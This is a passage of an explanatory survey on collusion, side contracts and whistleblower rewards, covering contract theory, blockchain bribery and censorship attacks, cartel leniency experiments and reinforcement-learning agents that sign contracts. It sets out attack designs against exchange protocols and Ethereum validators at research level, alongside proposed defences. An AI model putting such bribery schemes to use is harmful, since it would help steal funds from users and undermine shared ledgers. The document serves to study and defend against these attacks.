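Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Contracting with Third Parties*, look more closely at what the colluders' own enforcer can know. A buyer and a seller each invest in a future trade, and no outsider can tell how much either has invested. A contract could require both to report the investments and fine them if their reports differ. But they will agree to cancel a fine that destroys something valuable, so the money should go to a third party. Earlier economists objected that a corrupt third party could conspire with the buyer to provoke a dispute and share the seller's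 fine. Baliga and Sjöström reply that the conspirators would also need a judge to enforce their deal, and that this judge should face the same limits as the one who supervises the main contract.

The order of moves is:

1. The third party may secretly offer a side contract to the buyer or the seller, who accepts or refuses.
2. The buyer and the seller invest, and each sees what the other has done.
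3. Chance affects the costs and benefits of the trade, and both see the result.
4. The main judge hears their reports in private, then orders a trade and any payments.
5. If there is a side contract, a second judge hears the colluders in private and orders payments between them.
6. The buyer and the seller may secretly renegotiate the trade.

| | Can the main judge verify it? | Can the second judge verify it? |
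|---|---|---|
| The investments and the effects of chance | No | No |
| The trade that the main judge orders | Yes | Yes |
| Reports and payments under the main contract | Yes | No |
| Reports and payments under the side contract | No | Yes |

In Baliga and Sjöström's design, the main judge always orders "no trade", so the order reveals nothing about the reports. If the reports agree and only one party invested the wrong amount, that party pays the other. If the reports disagree, both parties pay a fine to the third party. The buyer and the seller then renegotiate "no trade" into the best available trade.

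Suppose the fine is 100 each. By lying, the buyer loses 100 and brings the third party 200, so together they gain 100. If the third party then paid the buyer, say, 150, each would be 50 better off. But at the second hearing, the third party can insist that the buyer told the truth and that nobody paid a fine, and the second judge cannot check this. Past payments also don't change what either colluder wants now, so no set of questions makes the truth the only equilibrium. The judge could punish both colluders for telling different stories. Honesty would then be an equilibrium, but so would giving the same answers regardless of what had happened. A buyer who expects the same answers regardless will not lie to the main judge.

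The result depends on a test that favors the designer. Baliga and Sjöström count a side contract as defeated if it fails in at least one equilibrium, whereas Kelkar and colleagues count a design as defeated if the colluders succeed in at least one. Colluders who could rely on each other to tell the second judge the truth would collect the fine and share it. Baliga and Sjöström add an opening stage in which a buyer or seller who expects a conspiracy can claim the payoff from an honest deal, and they prove that every equilibrium is then efficient. But their proof that an efficient equilibrium exists still assumes that colluders cannot rely on each other to tell the truth at the second hearing. The design also requires both hearings to stay private. If the main contract ran on a public blockchain, the second judge could look up whether anyone had paid the fine.

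In one variation, the third party can report the conspiracy. Two workers produce something together, and neither sees how hard the other works. If output falls short, the third party receives all of it, which gives both workers a reason to work hard. Without private reports this arrangement fails, because the third party can pay one worker to slack off. Baliga and Sjöström therefore let the third party secretly accuse a worker when output is low. The accused worker pays a fine, half to the third party and half to the other worker. The second judge cannot see who made an accusation, so the third party cannot credibly promise to stay silent, and a worker who expects to be accused refuses the bribe.

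### Letting one agent hire the other

A principal can also give up control of the side contract and hire one agent, who hires the other. In *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998), an architect designs a building and a builder constructs it. The builder can judge the architect's effort from the plans, but nobody else can see the builder's effort. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds. Neither agent has any money, so the principal cannot fine them for failure.

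Suppose the project succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the builder and the architect both work, 40 per cent if only the builder does, 30 per cent if only the architect does, and 20 per cent if neither does. The table shows the lowest expected payment by the principal that gets both to work, for two pairs of effort costs.

| Cost of effort (architect, builder) | Agents cannot collude | Builder hires architect | Architect hires builder |
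|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 10) | 20 | 20 | 26.7 |
| (16, 3) | 20.8 | 32 | 29.6 |

In the first row, delegating to the builder costs the principal nothing. The builder receives 25 if the project succeeds, pays the architect 5 and keeps 20, which is just enough to make the builder's own effort worthwhile. The payment of 25 must also exceed 23.3, or the pair would rather both be idle, and 10, or the builder would save money by letting the architect shirk. Delegation to the builder is free whenever the payment that covers the architect's cost and keeps the builder working also meets both conditions.

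In the second row, the architect's effort is expensive. A builder would pay for it only if he received at least 40 for success. An architect in charge needs only 37, because good plans make the builder's effort more productive. The builder will work for 6 on success if the plans are good, compared with 15 if they are poor, so the architect gains by drawing good ones. Baliga and Sjöström prove that no contract based on public reports can do better.

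In this model, letting the agents sign again or renegotiate later makes no difference, because they can put everything into one side contract at the start. The agents' lack of money matters more. If the builder could bear the loss from a failed project, the principal could in effect sell the builder the whole project and pay only for the effort, which comes to 14 in the first row. Tirole makes a similar exception for a supervisor who does not mind risk and can take over all the profits and losses.

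Delegation also changes the bargaining between the agents. *Collusion and delegation under information control* (2020) cites earlier work for the point that an agent hired directly can refuse a side contract and still work for the principal, while an agent hired through the supervisor has to accept the supervisor's terms. It also cites one model in which delegation is best when the agent has two possible types, and another in which it can be worse when there are three.

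### Creating secrets on purpose

In the second row of the table, collusion costs the principal at least 8.8. Baliga and Sjöström show that secret, random pay can remove this cost. The builder reports on the architect's effort, and each agent's pay is sometimes zero. Because the agents cannot see each other's pay, one who promised a bribe can always claim to have no money for it. Baliga and Sjöström doubt that a court could enforce random pay. If the reports are kept secret instead, the principal could bribe the builder to accuse a hard-working architect and so avoid paying the architect's wage.

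Ortner and Chassang apply random pay to monitors in *Making Corruption Harder* (2018). Suppose a contractor can gain 20 by using poor materials. A monitor always notices and can report it, which costs the contractor 40. A later audit exposes any false report and costs the monitor their wage, but it comes too late to punish the contractor. A monitor with a wage of 20 will stay silent for a bribe of 20, which takes the contractor's whole gain. If the contractor knows the wage, the principal must therefore pay every monitor 20.

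Now suppose the principal secretly pays half the monitors 20 and the rest nothing. A tiny bribe works only half the time, so the contractor gains 20 from the materials but loses 20 on average in penalties. A bribe of 20 always works but again uses up the whole gain. Either way, the contractor has no reason to cheat, and the average wage has fallen from 20 to 10. Optimally spreading the higher-paid half's wages between zero and 20, instead of paying them all 20, lowers the average to about 6.1.

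If randomly paid monitors could show contractors their payslips, a contractor could cheat whenever the monitor was unpaid and buy the monitor's silence for almost nothing. Ortner and Chassang find that whether random pay works better than a fixed wage depends on what monitors and contractors already hide from each other, which the principal does not observe.

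## Who would enforce a collusion agreement, and have such contracts been built?

Courts will not uphold a collusion agreement, so theorists usually assume a substitute enforcer, such as Laffont and Martimort's third party or Baliga and Sjöström's second judge. A real private enforcer might keep the deposits or go to the police. A smart contract could replace that enforcer, but only if it can check whether somebody has broken the agreement.

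### Cartels on a shared ledger

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep and no single user can easily alter. Schrepel (2019) argues in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* that a blockchain could make cartels more stable in two ways. Members who record their sales on it can detect cheating sooner, which matters because conflicts among members end about half of all cartels. Outsiders see only transfers between pseudonymous accounts, or nothing if the blockchain is private. Schrepel expects cartels that fear detection less to raise prices further, although competition authorities could still notice the prices themselves.

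Schrepel's scenarios are hypothetical. In one, four firms each send ten tokens to a smart contract, which redistributes them according to how each firm behaves and requires any firm that cheats to pay in more. The contract controls only the money it already holds, so it cannot collect that extra payment from a firm that refuses. In the earlier example of two firms that share a monopoly profit of 225, undercutting earns a firm almost 112.5 more than its share, so each would have to lock up about that much in advance.

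Smart contracts can also increase competition. *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (Cong and He, 2017) models two established sellers whom buyers trust and a newcomer who might be a fraud. The newcomer cannot make payment depend on delivery without a smart contract, so buyers stay away. A smart contract lets an honest newcomer offer a refund for non-delivery and enter the market.

The same technology helps the established sellers collude. In the model, each seller knows only whether customers came to it, and in some periods no buyers come at all. In a simple version, two sellers split a profit of 1 whenever buyers come, either can take the whole profit by undercutting, and no buyers come in 30 per cent of periods. A seller without customers cannot tell whether there were no buyers or the other seller undercut it, so it has to respond to both with a price war. If the war is permanent,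 collusion holds only if the sellers value a payoff in the next period at least 71 per cent as much as the same payoff now. If they share a ledger that records every sale, they can ignore the periods without buyers, and the threshold falls to 59 per cent.

Buyers may therefore end up better or worse off. Cong and He suggest that regulators could separate the people who keep the records from the firms that use them, so that sellers cannot monitor each other's trade.

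### What a program can and cannot enforce

A smart contract can act only on data that reach the blockchain. This is enough for the two cloud providers, whose agreement depends only on their recorded answers. A cartel's agreement to divide up territories is harder to enforce, because a secret discount or a delivery across the agreed border reaches the blockchain only if somebody reports it, and that person may lie.

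Programs also cannot adapt to events that their programmers did not foresee. Schrepel suggests that colluders could gain flexibility by putting part of their agreement in an ordinary legal contract, but that part would no longer be certain to execute. A cartel would give up more than certainty, because a court would refuse to uphold the legal part.

A contract on a public blockchain can expose colluders, because anyone can read its terms and investigators can sometimes connect an account to a person. Colluders also face the risk that the code is faulty or, in an extreme case, that the blockchain's community overrides it. In 2016, as Landis and Schwartzbach recount, an attacker exploited a fault in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum, and took cryptocurrency worth about $60 million. Ethereum's community changed its software to reverse the theft, and the blockchain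 split in two.

The first proposals for illegal smart contracts concerned acts that a program can check. In 2016, Juels, Kosba and Shi described "criminal smart contracts", including one that would pay for a stolen cryptographic key after verifying that the key worked. The idea extends naturally to bribing the people who run a blockchain, since most of their work for it is recorded on the ledger.

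### Bribes and counter-bribes in an exchange protocol

Miners on Bitcoin and validators on Ethereum take turns producing blocks, which are batches of transactions, and each chooses which ones go in their own block.

This power matters for the hashed time-locked contract, a common tool for swapping cryptocurrencies. Bob locks up a payment for Alice. She can claim it by revealing a secret before a deadline, and after the deadline Bob can take it back. Bob can cheat by bribing block producers to leave out Alice's claim until the deadline has passed. Suppose the payment is 100, Alice offers a fee of 1, and four blocks remain before the deadline. Bob could offer 2 per block, spending 8 on bribes to recover the 100.

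A 2021 design called MAD-HTLC was meant to turn the producers against Bob. Bob also locks up a deposit, here 20, and needs a second secret to get the payment back. Anyone who knows both secrets can take both the payment and the deposit. If Bob bribes the producers until the deadline passes and then reveals his secret, the producers, who already know Alice's, take the full 120.

Wadhwa, Stöter and colleagues found in *He-HTLC* that this reward creates a new form of collusion, which they call reverse bribery because the producer bribes Bob. A producer can offer Bob 21 for his secret, seize the 120 and keep 99. Bob gets 1 more than the deposit he would have recovered by being honest, and Alice loses her payment.

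Their own design lets producers seize only the deposit and destroys the payment of 100, which leaves too little to share with Bob. Bob must also reveal his secret several blocks before he can collect. The producer of each of those blocks could seize 20, so Bob would have to bribe each one with at least that much. Over a wait of six blocks, the bribes would use up the entire 120. A smaller deposit requires a longer wait.

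In *Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack*, Awathare (2025) then described an attack on this design in which Alice and Bob are both honest. The producers agree among themselves to hold back Alice's claim. When the deadline passes, Bob assumes she won't claim and reveals his secret to get his money back. The producers now know both secrets, so they seize the deposit and share it. To make the agreement binding, each producer locks up its own deposit in a side contract that pays those who left out the claim.

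| What happens | Alice gets | Bob gets | Producers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice claims and nobody cheats | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| MAD-HTLC: producers seize everything | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| MAD-HTLC: a producer buys Bob's secret | 0 | 21 | 99 |
| He-HTLC: producers hide Alice's claim | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The table leaves out fees and any bribes Bob pays. The problem in both designs is that they pay the enforcer out of forfeited money, which gives the enforcer a reason to cause the forfeit.

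Awathare's replacement takes that power away from producers and has Alice lock up a deposit too. If Bob bribes producers to hide her claim, Alice can destroy the payment. But under the fee schedule she pays more to do this than to let Bob have his refund, so a purely self-interested Alice has a reason not to carry out the threat.

A game-theoretic proof supports each of these attacks, and neither paper reports that anyone has used the attacks to steal money. Wadhwa and colleagues implemented their defence on Bitcoin, where its fees were similar to those of an average transaction. Awathare implemented the later defence on Bitcoin and Ethereum.

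### Buying Ethereum validators

An Ethereum validator deposits 32 ETH, the blockchain's currency, and earns rewards for proposing blocks and voting on them. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, wrote three smart contracts that could damage the system for far less than the validators' total deposits, which came to about $115 billion in 2025. People often take that total as the cost of an attack.

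The first buys votes to remove an honest validator's block from the record. Suppose an honest validator publishes a block and the briber controls the next two turns. The briber pays validators to vote for the block before it, builds a rival branch from there and pays for votes on that branch too. If the rival branch collects more votes, the honest block drops out of the record. By the paper's formula, a briber with 10 per cent of the deposits succeeds if validators who take bribes hold at least 48 per cent of the rest by value.

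The bribe only has to replace the small reward for an honest vote. In every case where the attack works, the total bribe is below 0.09 ETH, or about $334. The validators' deposits do not deter them from taking it, because the rules confiscate a deposit for contradictory votes but not for a vote in favour of a rival block. The client's job deposit in the cloud example has the same weakness.

The second contract pays validators to leave, which increases the briber's share of those who remain. A program can verify that a validator has left Ethereum, whereas no program can verify that a Bitcoin miner has switched off their machines for good. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues solve this game by backward induction:

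1. The briber announces a payment for leaving.
2. Each validator compares the payment with the future rewards from staying. These rewards grow as others leave, because fewer validators share them.
3. To get the number of departures it wants, the briber must therefore offer what the last validator to leave would have earned by staying.

In their example, the largest group of validators raises its share of the deposits from 23.9 to 33 per cent, enough to threaten the blockchain's ability to keep working. About 318,000 other validators would have to leave. The last of them could expect to earn about 1.5 ETH a year by staying, which is worth 9.23 ETH over nine years at an annual discount rate of 8 per cent. Paying each of them that amount would cost about 2.9 million ETH.

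The briber's larger share of the rewards would not cover this, so the attack makes sense only for someone with another source of profit. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues put the necessary sum at about 250,000 ETH a year. That figure appears to spread the bribes over nine years without interest, and at their own discount rate it would be closer to 390,000. But the model leaves out what a departing validator could earn by investing the returned 32 ETH elsewhere, so a smaller bribe might be enough. A validator could also take the bribe and rejoin under a new name. Payments that continue only while the money stays out would prevent this, but the contract does not yet include them.

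The third contract sells influence over the random numbers that determine who proposes future blocks. A validator with one of the last turns in a round can change the result by withholding a block. With k such turns there are 2^k possible results, and the contract auctions the choice among them.

Soóki-Tóth and colleagues implemented all three contracts and measured their running costs. Setting one up, making an offer and claiming the money cost less than $10 in total transaction fees at July 2025 prices. They did not measure what share of validators would accept a bribe, which the model takes as given.

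Proposed technical defences include finalising each block almost immediately, which would leave no time to build a rival branch, and returning deposits more slowly, which would make leaving more expensive. Ethereum could also pay more for honest work, though this could cause inflation, or reward validators who report bribery. Colluders could counter a reward for reporting with the retaliation deposits that Kelkar and colleagues analyse.

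### Users who collude against block producers

Landis and Schwartzbach describe an attack with the roles reversed, in which users attack block producers. Users compete for space in a block by offering tips, and the producer accepts the highest tips. Suppose three users compete for two places, and everyone knows that they value a place at 6, 10 and 14. The two who value a place most each tip just over 6 to outbid the third, so the producer gets about 12.

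Now suppose that the users can sign contracts and the user with value 14 signs first. This user commits to a tiny tip if the others commit to an even smaller one, and to the usual tip of 6 if they refuse. If all comply, the first signer is certain of a place and the other two have equal chances of getting the second. The user with value 6 gains, since they would otherwise get nothing. The user with value 10 also complies, because a half chance of 10 is worth 5, which is more than the 4 they would get from the ordinary auction.

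| Who signs first | User with value 6 | User with value 10 | User with value 14 | Producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| User with value 14 | 3 | 5 | 14 | 0 |
| User with value 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

The third row depends on a harsher threat. The user who values a place at 6 threatens to tip just over 10, which is more than the place is worth to them. That would shut out the middle user and leave the top user with 4, so both prefer the lottery. The top user still does worse than in the ordinary auction, so the abstract's statement that the attack benefits all users is not always true. In both cases the users gain less than the producer loses, because the lottery sometimes gives a place to somebody who values it less.

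The attack fails if the values are too far apart. Suppose n transactions compete for m places, the leader promises k users, including themselves, a free place, and L is the highest value among those who would lose the ordinary auction. A user with value v who refuses gets v − L. One who complies gets a place with probability (m − k)/(n − k). Complying is better if:

v / L < (n − k) / (n − m)

If 125 transactions compete for 100 places and only the leader is sure of one, no other user's value can be more than about five times L. If the leader gives free places to the 50 users with the highest values, the limit falls to three times L but no longer applies to those 50.

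Landis and Schwartzbach prove that, if demand does not exceed capacity by too much, the condition almost always holds in large samples from a Pareto distribution, in which most values lie near a minimum and a few are very high. They state a similar theorem for values spread evenly between zero and a maximum, but it seems too strong. With evenly spread values, v/L settles at exactly the limit as the sample grows, so for any fixed share of free places the attack works only about half the time. With three users and the top one leading, the chance is exactly one half. A leader who could see the values before choosing the number of free places would do better.

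The attack has been proved in theory but not implemented. It requires users to know one another's valuations and be able to sign contracts before the block closes. The contracts take up space on a blockchain, though users could run them on a cheaper one or reuse them for many blocks. Risk-averse users are also harder to draw into a lottery. The model doesn't let the producer respond, for example by refusing all tips below a minimum. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that enough users could block the attack by committing in advance not to comply, but only if they sign before the attacker does.

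Traders on currency exchanges already lose money to a cruder manipulation of transaction order. In a "sandwich attack", a bot buys just before a customer's purchase, pushing the price to the worst level the customer has agreed to accept, and sells just after it. The bot spends part of its gain on fees. In Landis and Schwartzbach's popsicle model, the first vendor's contract is still theoretical, but it would avoid this waste by having the customer pay the block producer directly.

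### Producers who shut each other out

Block producers can also collude against one another. *Rational Censorship Attack* (Yeo and Zhang, 2025) describes how a group with enough voting power ignores everybody else's blocks and shares all the rewards among its members.

In the first stage of the game, one producer decides whether to post a smart contract inviting others to join. In the second, the rest decide simultaneously whether to join and how much voting power to declare, so their decision points in the game tree form information sets. The contract admits applicants in random order until the group is large enough.

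Suppose ten producers have equal power and any six of them can run the blockchain. Each normally earns a tenth of the rewards. If one posts the contract and all the others apply, the poster and five applicants get a sixth each and the other four get nothing. An applicant has five chances in nine of getting in, so it earns about 9.3 per cent of the rewards on average. This is less than the original 10 per cent, but a producer who refuses while the others apply gets nothing. The producer who posts the contract is sure of a place and earns 16.7 per cent. Yeo and Zhang prove that posting the contract, joining and declaring one's true power is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even without bribes.

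The proof depends on what producers expect each other to do. If they expect everyone else to refuse, none of them gains by applying, so honest behaviour is also an equilibrium. The contract also takes no deposits, and the game ends once the group has formed, so the proof does not show that members will then exclude the others.

Yeo and Zhang also assume that the currency keeps its value as long as the group excludes fewer than some known number of producers. They argue that a few exclusions could be mistaken for network delays. But the contract is public, and the excluded producers would have seen it when they applied. The group could respond by disguising the contract or rewriting the blockchain without it.

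Yeo and Zhang propose two defences but consider neither complete. The blockchain could pay higher rewards when more producers take part, but a group that controls the blockchain could ignore this rule. Producers could also post many rival contracts, which would make it harder for any one to get enough members unless the producers agreed on which to join.

### Are block producers rational in this sense?

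Yeo and Zhang write that such attacks are typically not observed in practice, most likely, they think, because small ones would escape notice. They also concede that producers may not be as rational as the model requires. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, studies find that people often don't bid their true value, even though doing so is the best strategy. A few producers who declared false voting power, by mistake or out of malice, could deter the others from joining. Producers who can be identified may also fear punishment by an employer or the authorities.

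Another deterrent is that producers who damage a blockchain also reduce the value of the currency they hold. But someone who has bet on a fall in the currency's price has the opposite incentive. A model that includes only block rewards leaves out both incentives.

There is better evidence that producers look for profit beyond their ordinary work. Wadhwa and colleagues report that by 2021, miners with 99.9 per cent of Ethereum's computing power had started using private services that let them earn extra money from transactions. Landis and Schwartzbach also cite research that found Bitcoin miners leaving blocks partly empty while transactions were waiting. The miners may have been doing this to keep fees high, without a contract binding them to it.

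## How do people behave when they can sign side contracts or report their partners?

Experiments have mostly studied binding side payments separately from rewards for reporting partners. In some, players can commit to paying each other for cooperating. In cartel experiments, players can discuss prices but can't make binding agreements, and an authority offers leniency or money to a member who reports the cartel.

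### Binding payments in the prisoner's dilemma

Andreoni and Varian (1999) were the first to test such payments in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player offered to pay the other for cooperating, and both saw the offers before choosing whether to cooperate. Jackson and Wilkie's theory allows a much wider range of promises, so the experiment does not test their finding that promises can lead to inefficiency.

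In *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005) let players offer to pay each other for cooperating. Players 1 and 2 earned 6 and 7 if both cooperated, and 3 and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 9 (player 1) or 11 (player 2) and the other earned nothing. Defecting on a cooperator therefore gained player 1 an extra 3 and player 2 an extra 4. By backward induction, each player should offer the amount the other would gain by defecting, or possibly one unit more if offers have to be whole numbers, and both should then cooperate. The paper reports that cooperation rose from 26 per cent without payments to about 50 per cent with them.

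Their own experiment, published in 2007, posed a harder problem. In its three games, the predicted payments make cooperation worthwhile only for a player who expects the other to cooperate too. The table shows the first game, with payoffs in cents.

| Who cooperates | No payments | Player 1 offers 12, player 2 offers 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (40, 52) | (44, 48) |
| Only player 1 | (8, 60) | (24, 44) |
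| Only player 2 | (52, 8) | (40, 20) |
| Neither | (28, 24) | (28, 24) |

With these payments, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria of the second stage. Subgame perfection rules out mutual defection, but the argument takes some thought. If player 2 expected both players to defect, player 2 could offer 21 instead of 16. Cooperation would then be player 1's best action whatever player 2 did, so player 2 could defect and earn 39 instead of 24.

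Each of the 144 participants played one of the games for 25 rounds, changing partners within groups of four. In each game, 32 people could offer payments and 16 could not.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without payments | 15.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Cooperation with payments | 53.9% | 68.1% | 42.9% |
| Pairs in which both cooperated, after offers that fit the equilibrium | 54% | 60% | 29% |

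Payments roughly quadrupled cooperation, but play was still far from the prediction. About 53 per cent of the pairs made offers that fit a subgame-perfect equilibrium with mutual cooperation, but both players then cooperated in fewer than half of those pairs, so only about 24 per cent of all pairs followed such an equilibrium from start to finish. Results were worst in Game 3, perhaps because mutual defection is also consistent with subgame perfection in that game unless one of the offers is large.

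Some offers worked better than others that the theory treats as equally good. When an offer only just cancelled the gain from defecting, mutual cooperation was 32 percentage points less likely. One more cent could be enough. In Game 2, 27 pairs each offered 9, one cent above the minimum, and both players cooperated in 23 of them. In every game, equal offers also worked better than offers that widened the gap between the players' earnings. Players responded to what they would receive for cooperating but not to what they would have to pay.

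Charness and colleagues recruited mainly graduate students and undergraduates with very high grades, so other people might find the equilibrium less often. *Explicit versus Implicit Contracts for Dividing the Benefits of Cooperation* (Casari and Cason, 2007) cites earlier experiments in which informal agreements were more efficient than binding contracts.

### Rewards for reporting a cartel

Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007) studied groups of three firms that sold identical goods and set prices once. The firms could talk beforehand, but doing so exposed them to a fine of 10 per cent of their revenue. In one treatment, a firm that reported the cartel paid a smaller fine (leniency), and in another it received a share of the others' fines. In theory, this reward should leave the competitive price as the only equilibrium. But Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) report in *Fines,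 Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* that cartels formed more often with the reward than with ordinary fines. With leniency, fewer cartels formed and prices were lower than with ordinary fines.

Bigoni and colleagues then ran a repeated game with 390 people in Stockholm and Rome. Each player acted as one of two rival firms and chose a price from 0 to 12. If both firms charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points, and if both charged 9, each earned 180. A firm that charged 7 while its rival charged 9 earned 296 and left the rival with 20. After each round, a pair had an 85 per cent chance of staying together.

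Two players formed a cartel by agreeing on a price, though neither had to keep to it. Except in the treatment without enforcement, the authority had a 10 per cent chance of detecting a cartel each round and fined each member 200. Members could also report the cartel, either secretly before they saw each other's prices or openly afterwards. With fines only, a reporter still paid the full fine. With leniency, a lone reporter paid nothing, and with the reward, a lone reporter also received the other member's fine of 200.

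| | No enforcement | Fines only | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a pair without a cartel forms one, per round | 71.6% | 31.5% | 17.8% | 22.0% |
| Share of rounds with a cartel | 96.1% | 58.3% | 26.4% | 23.0% |
| Chance that a member reports the cartel, per round | – | 9.2% | 50.7% | 93.7% |
| Members who undercut the agreed price | 56.4% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 78.2% |
| Average price in cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
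| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Fines alone prevented many cartels but raised prices in those that still formed. The overall average price rose slightly, but the increase was only weakly significant. Cartel prices rose partly because members used the fines to punish each other for undercutting. When one member undercut the agreed price, the other reported the cartel 29 per cent of the time, even though this cost both of them 200. Reporting therefore worked like a retaliation contract that destroys both members' deposits. The average cartel price was 5.0 when members could report and 3.6 in comparable sessions when they could not.

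Players seem to have made these reports more out of anger than strategy. When they changed partners every round, and so could gain nothing from a reputation for punishing, they still reported 32 per cent of those who had betrayed them. Kelkar and colleagues worry that colluders may be unwilling to trigger a contract that destroys their own money, but some of these players did so without being paid.

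Leniency made betrayal safer, and 70 per cent of the players who undercut their partner also reported secretly. Such betrayals did lasting damage to trust. Almost 40 per cent of convicted cartels re-formed immediately with fines only, but few did with leniency. Players who betrayed an established partner later earned 119 points a round with leniency, compared with 160 with fines only. Fear of a long price war may explain why cartel members undercut each other less often with leniency than without enforcement, and why the overall price was not significantly lower. The figure of 7.0 for prices in cartels overstates the effect, because a secret report ended the cartel before the price war began.

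Hinloopen and Soetevent (2006) found that leniency led to more defection and lower prices, but did not stop dismantled cartels from re-forming. In their experiment, players stayed in the same group throughout and could not report before prices became public. Bigoni and colleagues think the chance to undercut and report at the same time explains much of the difference.

With the reward, members reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same round they formed them. The average price was the lowest of the four treatments at 4.0, but still above the competitive price of 3. However, 48 per cent of players tried to form a cartel, compared with 38 per cent with leniency. Many of them apparently did so in order to betray their partner. The Traitor's contract also creates this danger of entrapment, but here either member could hope to be the only one to report.

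Partners could also have exploited the reward by taking turns to report, so that the fines and rewards cancelled out over time, but no pair did.

### Racing to report first

Authorities often give the most leniency to whoever comes forward first. In *Ordered Leniency*, Landeo and Spier (2018) tested this policy with 288 students in the Boston area, grouped in pairs. A pair could commit an offence worth between 200 and 1,600 tokens to each partner, with a fine of 900 if detected. The chance of detection was 40 per cent if neither partner reported, and 90 per cent for the silent partner if only one did.

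Only the first player to report got a discount, and paid a fine of 420 under mild leniency or 300 under strong leniency. The table shows a player's expected fine, assuming that when both report, each is equally likely to be first.

| | Neither reports | Only this player reports | Only the partner reports | Both report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leniency | 360 | 900 | 810 | 900 |
| Mild leniency | 360 | 420 | 810 | 660 |
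| Strong leniency | 360 | 300 | 810 | 600 |

Strong leniency makes reporting the better choice whatever the partner does. Under mild leniency, a player should report only if they think the chance of their partner reporting is above 29 per cent. The players are therefore in equilibrium if both report or if both stay silent. Landeo and Spier expected most players to report, because earlier experiments had found that people tend to choose the less risky equilibrium.

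| | No leniency | Mild leniency | Strong leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders who reported | 6% | 76% | 90% |
| Offenders detected | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Average fine | 476 | 638 | 588 |
| Offences deterred, predicted | 8% | 54% | 31% |
| Offences deterred, observed | 27% | 17% | 19% |

Most players reported their partners, typically within three seconds. A modest discount was enough to break up most partnerships because partners did not trust each other to stay silent.

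The bottom row, calculated from the number of participants who went ahead with the offence, shows that offences were not deterred more often with leniency than without it. The differences between the three treatments were at most five pairs out of 48 and could be due to chance, but the large increase in deterrence that the theory predicts did not appear. Landeo and Spier suggest that some players overestimated their chances of reporting first. Under strong leniency, a player who was certain of reporting first would expect a fine of 300 instead of 600. A betrayal reward works by making the ringleader expect the partner to report, so this kind of overconfidence would weaken it.

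### Evidence from real cartels

Deterrence is harder to measure outside the laboratory, because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. If convictions rise after an authority introduces leniency, it may be catching a larger share of cartels, or there may be more cartels to catch.

Miller (2009) and Brenner (2009) tried to separate these explanations using records of detected cartels. According to Bigoni and colleagues, Miller found that the leniency policy the United States adopted in 1993 increased both detection and deterrence, while Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced its programme in 1996. Neither study shows what happened to prices, and the experiment with fines shows that prices can rise even as the number of cartels falls.

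Those who report can also face costs that leniency does not cover. Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues give the example of Lufthansa, which reported a cartel and then faced a €1.76 billion damages lawsuit from Deutsche Bahn. They ask whether Lufthansa would have come forward had it expected the claim. In the running example, the follower gains only 9 by reporting rather than staying silent, so even a small expected damages claim could keep it from reporting.

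### The missing penalty

In most cartel experiments, including all those described above, agreements are not binding, so participants can be rewarded for betrayal but colluders cannot set an enforceable penalty against it. None of these experiments lets colluders lock up deposits that a reporter would forfeit. The nearest case that Bigoni and colleagues mention is an experiment by Hamaguchi and colleagues (2009), who forced participants to collude and studied how quickly leniency broke up their cartels. Forcing people to join a cartel removes their choice about joining, but it does not by itself penalize reporting.

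The very high reporting rate with the reward is therefore weak evidence of how colluders would behave if they could sign a retaliation contract. In that treatment, a player who undercut a partner charging 9 and was the only one to report earned 296 + 200 = 496 points. A player who kept to the agreement earned 160 points on average if the partner did the same, after allowing for the risk of a fine. Ignoring later rounds, a deposit of just over 336 points, forfeited for undercutting or reporting, would have made keeping to the agreement more profitable. Each player started with 1,000 points, which was enough to cover such a deposit.

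## What happens when AI agents negotiate binding contracts?

Charness and colleagues let people choose how much to pay a partner for cooperating, but did not let them make the payment depend on anything else. Some experiments with AI agents let the players draft the terms themselves. In most of these experiments, everyone affected by a contract also signs it, so the results show whether agents can use contracts to help each other, but are much less informative about whether agents might use contracts to cheat someone who hasn't signed.

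### Agents that learn to contract

Early work used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues let such programs sign a contract before they play.

The game passes through a series of states. In each state every agent acts, and the state and the actions together determine the rewards and the next state. A contract adds a transfer to each agent's reward. The transfer can be negative and can depend on the state and the agents' actions, and the transfers add up to zero. One agent proposes a contract before play starts. If the others accept, it binds them all, and if they refuse, they play the original game.

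The main theorem dates from the first version, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022). If the agents can see the full state of the game and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total reward. With two agents, this holds because the proposer can use transfers to make it unprofitable for either agent to depart from the best joint plan, and can set the other transfers so that its partner gets slightly more than it would by refusing. The partner accepts and the proposer keeps the rest, so the proposer would lose by suggesting anything less efficient.

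In the contribution game, where both players get 2 if both contribute and nothing if neither does, the proposer would get almost 4 and the other player almost nothing. This outcome is efficient but very uneven, and the argument relies on a single agent making the proposal. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, both players can make promises without each other's consent, and they reach an inefficient outcome in the same game.

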